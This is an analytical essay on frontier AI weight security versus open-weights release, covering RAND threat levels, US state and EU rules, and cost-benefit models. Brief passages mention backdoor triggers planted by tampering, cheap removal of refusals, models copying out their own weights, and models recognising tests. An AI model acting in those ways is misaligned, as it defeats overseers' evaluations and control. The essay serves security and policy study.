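# Whether security requirements for frontier model weights conflict with open-weights release

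## Model weights, their protection and their release

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer can keep them private and let users reach the model only through a service, which makes it a closed model. Or the developer can publish them for anyone to download, which is called an open release and makes it an open-weights model. Governments and AI companies increasingly want the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, protected from theft. An open release gives the weights to everyone, including people who might have tried to steal them. Whether a country can sensibly want both protected weights and open releases became an active dispute in the United States in 2026.

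### What a thief gets

Training is the main expense in developing a model. A developer runs the model over enormous quantities of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights until its outputs improve. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

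*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's work on weights, compares the theft of weights with the theft of a training technique. A stolen technique is of little use without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, whereas someone who steals a weight file can immediately run the model, or change its behaviour by further training (fine-tuning), without doing any research of their own. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak by 2024, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

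### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model decides who gets an account, can watch for misuse, and can switch the model off. The US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled all access to both late on 12 June 2026. This would have been impossible if the models' weights had been openly released.

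Users of an open-weights model run it on their own machines or on rented ones. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says this helps confidentiality, since a hospital or a bank does not have to send its data to the developer. Running the model this way also makes misuse harder to monitor, and the developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party who could take the file down.

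Anyone who holds the weights can also modify them. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can fine-tune those refusals away with little cost or effort. Users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, and standard evaluations often miss the damage. Licence terms are a poor substitute for control. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military users allegedly adapted its models anyway. *Beyond the Binary* also distinguishes open weights from full open source. Many "open" releases leave out the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

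Users also find prompts that get past a closed model's safeguards, and a competitor can train its own model on the closed model's answers, a practice called distillation. The developer can respond by closing accounts or patching the service, whereas after an open release it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 attack vectors in nine categories. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies, and looked for evidence of each attack method in real break-ins. Many of the vectors are ordinary hacking that exploits outdated software, exposed passwords or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Other vectors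 involve people or force, such as bribery, extortion, placing an agent among job candidates, and military takeover. An attacker needs only one way in, so a company that is well defended against hacking can still lose its weights through bribery.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defined a security level for each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

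| Class of attacker | Upper limit of resources for one operation | Matching level | One measure at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | Staff log in with multifactor authentication |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | Weights stay on servers, never on local devices |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
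| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state infrastructure | SL4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

To assign defences to security levels, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack on an average technology company would be for each class of attacker. A defence first appears at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attack vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company can therefore be well protected against criminals but have no defence against several methods that a foreign intelligence service uses.

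The SL4 measure uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, relying on the large size of the weight file to slow a theft. If the limit were one megabyte a second, to take an illustrative figure, copying out one terabyte would take more than eleven days, which gives someone time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive.

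The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The levels are best read as informed estimates. RAND does not present them as a standard or a compliance regime, and it does not say which level any given model needs.

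RAND discusses open release only briefly. Its study sets aside models whose weights are not critical to secure, and says that once a developer has published a model, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it." RAND thinks the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access, so the risk assessment comes before the choice between securing the weights and releasing them. This position is coherent, but RAND does not name who should assess the risks, and it calls the assessment of large-scale risk a "nascent field". The study also deals only with theft, copying and mimicry, so its remark about copies does not cover an attacker who tampers with the weights before the developer publishes them.

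### Who wants secure weights, and who wants open ones

Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their models. The public case for security rests on two further worries, which a person can hold separately. One is that criminals or terrorists might run a stolen model without its safeguards to mount cyberattacks or help make weapons. The other is that a hostile or competing state might benefit from a stolen model that it could not yet build itself.

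Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe both worries as they apply to techniques, and their reasoning applies unevenly to weights. On rivalry, they point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American closed models on several benchmarks with reportedly a tenth of the computing power and budget. This illustrates the value of efficient methods to a country short of chips, but it is not an example of theft. A rival state with good engineers might well prefer the method to the model, because it could use the method to improve every later model it trains. A criminal gang would presumably prefer the model, because it could do a great deal with a working model but little with a training recipe.

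Fear of misuse and fear of a rival country are both reasons to secure model weights, though they call for different levels of security. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations and the best-known criminal hackers in OC3, so SL3 would address much of the concern about misuse. Keeping out a rival's intelligence service requires at least SL4. People with either concern can support the same security legislation without agreeing on which matters more. They will find it harder to agree on open release, because someone worried about misuse will consider what anyone could do with the model, while someone worried about a rival may want American open models to spread abroad before another country's do.

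More than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter in support of open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), by early August 2026, including OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models. The signatories argue that start-ups and universities can build on open models without paying to train their own, that competition lowers prices, and that customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company misses. They also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in developing them. Özcan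 and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open models contribute to the economy, so they relied on analogies, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run.

### Four kinds of rule

People who argue about AI security rules often run together four kinds of rule that bear on open release quite differently.

A duty to secure weights requires whoever holds them to protect them against theft, tampering or unauthorised transfer. It can come from a statute or from a company's own policy. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that tie a model's capabilities to safety measures, including security. The natural purpose of such a duty is to stop people from taking the weights without permission, and a developer who publishes them has given everyone permission. Whether a particular statute allows open release depends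 on its wording.

A duty to disclose security practices requires much less. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes transparency rules for frontier AI as requirements to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company evaluates and addresses catastrophic risks, and model cards, which accompany the release of a specific model. Under a pure disclosure rule, a developer could comply by truthfully describing weak security, and it would remain free to publish its weights.

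Under a pre-release approval rule, a regulator decides whether a developer may release a model. The clearest current example is the MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill announced by Senator Adam Schiff (Targeted News Service, 3 December 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. The paper counts two other serious frontier bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act and the less prescriptive FRONTIER Act, and all three would let the government block dangerous models. Such a rule can stop an open release even if its text never mentions weights. In principle, a regulator could let a developer offer a model as a service but not as a download.

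Much depends on which models a bill covers. Legislators usually set a capability threshold, a level of ability or a proxy for it above which extra duties apply. The common proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification.

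An export licence depends on who receives the model. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the directive that Anthropic received in June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for all customers. A public download page does not screen anyone, so an enforceable order of this kind over unpublished weights would in practice forbid their open release. An order to the developer comes too late once the weights are published, and Khawam argues that export controls can then work only at other chokepoints.

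Whether security requirements conflict with open release is therefore several questions, which may have different answers. The legal question is whether a developer can obey rules that require it to protect weights and still publish them. The second question is whether the reasons for security are consistent with allowing release. Someone who wants weights locked away because a thief might misuse them has to explain why anyone should be allowed to download them. The practical question is whether security is pointless when open models are only months behind the best closed ones. The political question is whether one coalition can support both strict security and open models, perhaps through rules that exempt less capable models, when its members want security for different reasons.

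## What security duties cover and when open release ends them

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law whose security clause covers only weights the developer has not released. The text of the European Union's security duty has no such limit, but the code of practice that spells it out also stops at publication. None of these duties therefore forbids an open release. They apply until the release, and some security problems that begin then fall outside almost all of them.

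### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

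New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's clause word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its text delays the duty to have a framework until 2028.

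None of the three laws defines "unreleased", but it makes more sense to apply the word to the weights than to the model. On this reading, a closed model's weights stay unreleased while the company keeps them private, and an open model's weights are released when the developer publishes them. A company that sells access to a closed model has released the model in the ordinary sense, and all three laws require it to publish a release date. If that release ended the security duty, the clause would stop protecting the weights while they were still secret and worth stealing. The laws also have a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others, and the legislators did not use it here.

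These laws set no security standard, since no clause names a level of protection or an attacker to keep out. But they require more than disclosure, because a developer must do what its own framework describes. In all three states the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its framework, and in New York and Illinois up to $3 million for a repeat violation. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The audit may matter more, because developers can remove details from the public version to protect their cybersecurity, while the auditor sees the full text. But the auditor compares the company with the Act and the company's own framework, and neither contains an outside benchmark for how secure the weights should be.

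### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the text, which requires providers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This standard is vague, but a provider with inadequate security breaks the law even if it describes that security honestly.

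Article 55 sets no end date for the security duty. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that protection should cover the model's entire lifecycle "if appropriate", and it lists accidental leaks and unauthorised releases as well as theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt a provider from the article. A chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows exceptions for free open-source models under two documentation duties, but none under the systemic-risk duties, which include cybersecurity.

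The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, sets out the security duties in detail. Providers may follow the Code or show compliance in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules began in August 2026. Under the chapter's Commitment 6, signatories must state which attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders and a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million, which is close to RAND's OC3 class. This minimum does not include foreign intelligence services, though signatories must also plan for "other expected threat actors".

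The chapter then lists measures for signatories to take: keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, set alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, encrypt stored weights, and run background checks on staff who might gain access. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

Commitment 6 of the Code exempts models weaker than the best open-weights model. It covers any other model "until its parameters", meaning its weights, "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Treating publication and deletion alike is reasonable if the purpose is secrecy, since the developer has no secret left to keep after either one. They differ for other purposes, because a published model can still cause harm and its users depend on the file being what the developer made.

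| Rule | Who sets the level of protection | Effect of publishing the weights | First incident report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | Ends the duty for those weights | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer | Ends the duty for those weights | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Illinois Act | The developer, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Ends the duty for those weights | 72 hours, as in New York |
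| Article 55 (EU) | The law, which requires "adequate" protection | None stated | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | The Code, through minimum attackers and listed measures | Ends Commitment 6 for those weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company trains a frontier model in 2028, when all these rules will apply, and plans from the start to publish the weights. It is large enough to be covered by the three state laws, sells in Europe and has signed the Code.

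During training the company saves checkpoints, copies of the partly trained weights from which it can resume after a fault. These are unreleased, so the company must protect them as its framework describes. It is slightly doubtful whether the state laws cover early checkpoints, because they define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than a set amount of computing power, which an early checkpoint has not yet had. The legislators probably meant to include them, because they count someone who has only begun such a training run as a frontier developer. Under the Code the company must include checkpoints in its register of copies, unless the exemption for weaker models applies, and it may tighten security in stages as the model becomes more capable. It must also check the training data for signs of tampering and run the model in isolated environments to stop it copying out its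 own weights.

A company can give outside testers access to a model while its weights remain unreleased. The state laws do not treat access for evaluation as deployment, so the company does not have to publish a report on the model first. The Code requires independent testing in most cases, and the testers may need the version with the fewest safeguards, which is also the version a malicious person would most want. The European Commission's chapter therefore requires extra security for this access and requires testers to have their own security procedures.

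In the weeks before release, the company may send copies of the model to hosting sites and cloud companies so that they can offer it on launch day. Sharing the model with these partners does not make it public, so the state clauses and Commitment 6 still apply. The Code's Commitment 4, unlike Commitment 6, could stop an open release, because it allows the company to put the model on the market only if the company finds the systemic risks acceptable. The company must give its reasons in a report to the EU's AI Office.

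If a partner's employee leaked the weights a week before their planned release, they would be publicly available for download, and on a literal reading Commitment 6 would end even though the company had not agreed to the early release. Under the state laws, the weights might still count as unreleased, since nobody entitled to release them had done so. The difference hardly matters for the leaked file, because nobody can make it secret again. But it would be perverse for a leak to excuse the poor security that caused it, especially as the Code lists unauthorised releases among the risks that signatories must keep acceptable. The sensible reading is that the company no longer has to secure the weights after the leak but remains answerable for any earlier failure to do so.

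On release day the company makes the model available for use, modification and copying, which all three states count as deployment. By then it must have published a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. Once the weights are published, the state security clauses and Commitment 6 no longer cover them. A company launching a closed model would have to publish the same report by the same day, but would also have to protect its weights for as long as it held them. The open developer's other European duties continue, including monitoring how people use the model and updating the AI Office if the risks change.

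If the company later fine-tunes an improved version, the security duties start again for the new weights because they are unreleased. A substantially modified version also needs its own transparency report. Versions that other people make from the published file mostly fall outside the rules. California and New York appear to treat people as frontier developers only if they have themselves used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. In Europe, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A hobbyist who strips the safeguards from the published model and leaves the result on an unprotected server probably breaks none of these security rules.

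### What security still does for an open model

Security mandates are irrelevant to the secrecy of weights that have already been published, as RAND noted. But a company that publishes its weights still has other things to protect, some before the release and some after it.

A company that plans to publish a model may decide to retrain it, delay it or keep it closed if testing shows that it gives serious help with a weapon. A leak takes away those options. If the tests go well and the company publishes the same file a week later, the leak does little harm beyond reducing the time that people who defend computer systems have to prepare. Security before release is therefore most valuable for models that the developer decides not to publish, and the developer cannot know in advance which those will be. The state clauses and Commitment 6 both cover the period before release, when this security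 is needed.

Someone with access to the weights or the training data could also tamper with a model so that it misbehaves when it meets a particular trigger, for instance by writing insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. Because a developer cannot recall published weights, protection against tampering matters more for a model that it will publish than for one it will keep. The three state laws expressly cover unauthorised modification as well as transfer. Commitment 6 addresses tampering less directly. Its stated concern is unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, but its measures include checking training data and vetting staff who can alter the weights.

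After release, users need to know that they have the real file. An attacker could take over the developer's account on a hosting site and replace the weights, or upload an altered copy under a similar name. The usual defence is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. The developer publishes the hash, and users compute the hash of their own download and check that it matches. This fails if the attacker can also replace the published hash, so a careful developer signs the hash with a private key, which then has to be kept secret.

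Neither the state clauses nor Commitment 6 requires any of this for published weights. Article 55 might, because it has no end date and a provider could hardly call its protection adequate if outsiders could replace the file on its download page. But neither the article nor Recital 115 mentions the authenticity of copies, and a company that follows the Code can cite the Code's end date. This is the clearest gap in the rules, and legislators could close it by requiring developers to sign the weights they publish, which would not make any model less open.

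A company that publishes one model's weights usually holds others that it does not publish, such as those of a larger model, an unfinished successor or a version without safeguards. The state clauses continue to cover these unpublished weights. The Code's glossary supports the same conclusion, because it defines one model as potentially having many versions and applies each rule to the relevant ones.

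The value of this protection depends on whether an outsider could rebuild the unpublished version from the published one. A version that only lacks refusals is easy to rebuild, because users can fine-tune refusals away cheaply, as Özcan and colleagues pointed out. Protecting it achieves little once the other version is public. Protection does more good for a larger model, or for a version trained on dangerous material that the developer filtered out of the public one, because these are harder to rebuild. Commitment 6 does not make this distinction. The version without refusals is about as capable as the published model, so the exemption for weaker models does not cover it, and the company must keep protecting something others can make themselves. This wastes some effort but does not obstruct the release.

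### Reporting incidents when the weights are public

The state laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include cases where someone accesses, modifies or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation and this results in death or bodily injury. Here the legislators left out the word "unreleased", so the definition can in principle cover public weights. It will seldom apply to them, because the developer has authorised everyone to download them. But swapping a file on the official download page would probably count as an unauthorised modification, and the developer would have to report it if someone were hurt as a result.

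If a developer publishes weights under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards, a user who removes them has arguably modified the weights without authorisation, a term the laws do not define. But on that reading, developers would have to report changes that users make to copies on their own machines, which developers cannot see. The definition fits better if it covers only copies the developer controls.

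Because the definition requires an injury, it is also narrow for secret weights. New York's first version was broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, unauthorised access to weights could count as a reportable incident if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the compromise or release of weights in similar terms. Under the final text, if a foreign agency copied a closed model's weights and studied them without injuring anyone, the theft alone would not have to be reported in any of the three states. The Code is stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The company whose partner leaked the file a week early might therefore have to report the leak in Europe but not in the United States.

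The Code defines the exfiltration of weights as access or transfer "from their secure storage", so an ordinary download of open weights does not count. However, signatories must also report serious harm in which their model was involved, whoever was running it. If someone uses a downloaded copy in a serious cyberattack, the developer must report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement, or within two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Such incidents are harder to discover with an open model, because the developer cannot search its own logs as the operator of a closed model can. It depends instead on police and press reports, public forums and other outside sources that the Code suggests. The Code also calls for an analysis of the cause, including the user's inputs to the model. The developer of an open model will rarely have these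 inputs, but it need only report to the best of its knowledge.

The state laws also have a harm-based category, but its threshold is very high. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This category applies to open and closed models alike. Below that threshold, the duty to report can depend on how the user got the weights. If someone used stolen weights to plan the fatal poisoning of one person, the developer would have to report the death once it learned of the connection. It probably would not have to if the poisoner had used the model in the same way but downloaded the weights from the developer's own page.

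The New York governor's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would let a developer's report on a model that other people have altered describe the limits of what the developer knows. The reporting section of the final RAISE Act has no such provision, though the Act lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

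## Whether the case for security is also a case against open release

A company can obey the state and European security duties and still release a frontier model openly. Someone could accept this and still think the arrangement absurd. If it is worth millions of dollars to keep a file away from a criminal gang, why let the gang download it a month later? In steps, the objection runs:

1. A developer must protect a model's weights because it would be too dangerous for hostile actors to have them.
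2. An open release lets everyone have the weights, including hostile actors.
3. Therefore a developer must not openly release a model whose weights it must protect.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes close to making this consistency argument, calling it irresponsible to release the weights of models that can create weapons of mass destruction. Its version covers only extremely dangerous models, and the paper accepts that open releases have clear benefits.

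The case for securing a model's weights is also a case against releasing them only if the model is dangerous enough. A developer should pay for security when it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. It should withhold the weights from the public only when publishing them would do more harm than good, which is usually a much higher bar because the public also loses the benefits of release. A moderately dangerous model can therefore be worth securing while it is closed and still be worth publishing. Whether a model meets the higher bar depends partly on why anyone wants its weights protected.

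### If the worry is misuse

The argument is strongest when the threat is criminals and terrorists. A theft usually gives the weights to one group skilled enough to steal them, which has reasons not to share its copy. An open release also gives them to a great many people who could never have stolen them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which presents an economic model of release decisions, calls these people opportunistic adversaries. They have almost no other way to get an equally capable model, so nearly all the abilities they get from a release are new to them.

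A developer cannot recall weights once they are stolen or openly released. Police might seize the computers of a gang that stole them, but nobody can seize every copy of released weights on the internet. People with a copy can also remove the model's refusals. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open models, cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

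Open release is safer than theft in some ways. If a theft goes unnoticed, defenders face attacks from a model they do not know criminals have. Defenders can prepare for a planned release, and afterwards they can test the same file the attackers use. The developer also chooses which version to publish, whereas a thief may steal one with no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist malicious fine-tuning over ten times better than defences added after training. Even removable refusals do some good in Commey's model, because they deter casual users who would not bother to remove them.

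Someone who has the weights also needs the hardware to run them. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its open-weights model Kimi K3. The hardware demands prevent some petty criminals from running the model, but they also prevent small hospitals from doing so, and anyone with money can rent the chips.

### If the worry is a rival state

If the concern is what a rival government's army or secret police could do with an American model's weights, the consistency argument applies in full. The rival has the same model after an open release as after a theft, and everyone else having it too does not address that concern.

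If the concern is relative position, theft and open release differ more. A theft lets the rival catch up with the United States and pull ahead of every country that has only paid access. An open release also lets the rival catch up, but other countries get the weights at the same time, and some of them may build their industries on an American model. American companies and agencies gain too, though mostly in control and lower prices, since many could already buy access to the closed version. The American government would also know about an open release, whereas after an undetected theft it might keep planning around a lead it had already lost.

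The argument weakens further if the rival already has an equally good model, whether it built, stole or downloaded it. Commey works out this case. Let Δb be the yearly gain in ordinary benefits from an open release, Δh the yearly harm that defenders prevent with the model, and Δm the yearly harm from extra opportunistic misuse. Let ΔI be the one-off loss from being unable to recall the weights and ρ the discount rate, which converts that loss into a yearly cost. Release is then better than control when

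Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI.

The rival does not appear in the formula, because its abilities are the same whether or not the model is released. At Commey's illustrative discount rate of 0.35, a one-off loss of $1 billion counts as $350 million a year, and the yearly net benefits would have to exceed that. Keeping the model closed could still be right, but only to prevent misuse by others.

A government worried about rivals therefore has a good reason to oppose an open release only while the rival lacks an equal model and would need long enough to get one that the delay matters. Some of the threats it fears do not depend on open release. In its reply to the July 2026 open letter supporting open models, Anthropic pointed out that the most dangerous foreign model might be one that a rival trains in secret and never publishes.

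### If the worry is commercial

A case for security that rests on protecting trade secrets is not a case against open release. Theft harms a company because it takes a model the company did not agree to give away, whereas open release is the company's own choice. A company can therefore guard its weights and still choose to release them, just as a restaurant can lock up its recipes and still publish a cookbook.

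A company's security is weak evidence of how dangerous its model is. Commey notes that closed access protects subscription income and usage data whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a company may keep a model closed even when the public would be better off with it open. A company may also publish a model to undercut a competitor or set a technical standard, while other people are harmed by any misuse. A company's decision to release or withhold a model is therefore not good evidence of what the public interest requires.

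### An equally capable model may already be public

The most common reply to the consistency argument is that hostile actors can already get something just as good. If so, a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out how to assess this. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties.

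Kapoor and colleagues applied this analysis to the models of early 2024 and found that the marginal risk varied by harm. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same ones. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and good defences were hard to find. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked left out part of the analysis.

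In 2024, NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought phishing might be the largest near-term concern. Its report advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it covered only the models available at the time.

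Developers now use the same reasoning to justify particular releases. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Meta's model did no better than similar open models on chemical and biological tests, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the hacking ability of a model from the American company Reflection was similar to that of comparable open models.

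The argument that release adds little risk when similar models are already public does not help a developer whose model is better than all of them. It can also fail for weaker models, because a public model may match a new one at finding software flaws but not at carrying out a whole intrusion. The comparison therefore has to be made task by task. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives, and that a comparison on release day can miss what later fine-tuning makes possible.

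A subtler problem, raised in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of twenty releases raised some risk by 5%, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would raise the risk to more than two and a half times its original level. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk beforehand and measuring each addition against it. Without such a level, the marginal-risk reply can justify each release even when nobody would have accepted the total risk of the series.

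AI agents might provide another substitute, besides existing models, by rebuilding something that its developer has withheld. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of this for specialised biology software whose makers publish only partial information. If agents can rebuild these tools, withholding them protects less than their makers intend.

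### Security may last only until testing is done

A developer may protect a new model because it does not yet know what the model can do. It is then assuming only that the weights might be too dangerous for hostile actors to have, which is a weaker premise than the argument needs. If testing shows that they are not too dangerous, the developer no longer has that reason to secure the weights or keep them secret.

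The reply fails if the tests find a serious danger, because the precaution then becomes a reason not to publish. It also fails if the tests are inconclusive. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. This makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

Some people want to use the waiting period for defence as well, by giving the model to selected defenders first and publishing it later. Commey calculates when this works. Suppose defenders finish putting protection in place at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the developer publishes after τ years. If both events are equally likely at any moment, whatever has gone before, the chance that defenders finish before attackers get a substitute and before the release is

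μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, then μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, and a one-year head start succeeds only about 11% of the time. Even an unlimited delay would barely improve those odds, succeeding one time in nine, so defenders would have to work faster.

### The benefits may outweigh the harms

A supporter of open release can also grant that hostile actors would gain something but argue that everyone else would gain more. The supporter then answers the consistency argument directly, by accepting that the weights are dangerous but denying that this is enough reason to withhold them.

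The argument that the benefits of open release outweigh its risks fails when the worst outcome is so bad that ordinary benefits cannot make up for it, as *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes of weapons of mass destruction. The argument is also weak when people could get most of the benefits from a closed model. A student can get help with homework without the weights, but a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company might need them.

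Commey's simulations show that the best release policy depends on the assumptions, so logic alone cannot settle the choice. They compare closed access, a head start for defenders, open release with safeguards and open release with almost none, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, closed access in 18.3% and open release with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for closed access rose to 32.3%. These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data.

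### Theft and release compared in numbers

An example with hypothetical figures shows what has to change for the argument to fail. The figures cover two years and measure harms and benefits against a world in which the model stays closed and nobody steals it.

With ordinary security, there is a 10% chance that one capable group steals the weights and does $2 billion of harm with them, so the expected harm is $200 million. Strong security costs $50 million and cuts the chance to 2%, which lowers the expected harm to $40 million. Strong security is worth buying because it prevents $160 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs.

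An open release would give the weights to the same group, which would do its $2 billion of harm, and to many other people, who would do another $3 billion. It would also bring $2 billion of benefits that closed access could not, partly by helping defenders prevent attacks. The release would leave the world $3 billion worse off, so the conclusion of the consistency argument is correct in this case.

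The release does two and a half times as much harm as a successful theft, but 125 times the expected harm from theft under strong security, mostly because the theft will probably never happen. Even if theft were certain, a closed model would cost $2 billion and an open one $3 billion. On these figures, it is therefore wrong to argue, as people sometimes do, that a developer might as well publish because spies will get the weights anyway.

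| Change to the assumptions | Expected theft harm that strong security prevents, at a cost of $50 million | Net effect of open release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $160 million | $3 billion loss | Keep closed, with strong security |
| Release brings $6 billion of benefits | $160 million | $1 billion gain | Publish |
| An equal public model cuts all harms and benefits by 90% | $16 million | $300 million loss | Keep closed, with ordinary security |
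| An equal public model cuts harms by 90% but benefits by only half | $16 million | $500 million gain | Publish |

Raising the benefits to $6 billion produces a true counterexample. Strong security would be worth its cost as long as the model stayed closed, but publishing the model would be even better.

The cases with an equal public model show what the marginal-risk reply leaves out. An existing model reduces both the harm and the benefit of a new release. If it reduces both by the same proportion, a release that would do more harm than good still does, though on a smaller scale. That changes only if the existing model serves attackers better than it serves everyone else, which could happen if criminals adopt a foreign model that banks and government agencies refuse to use. People who rely on marginal risk should therefore say who already uses the alternatives, as well as how good those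 alternatives are.

### Whether open models help attackers or defenders in computing

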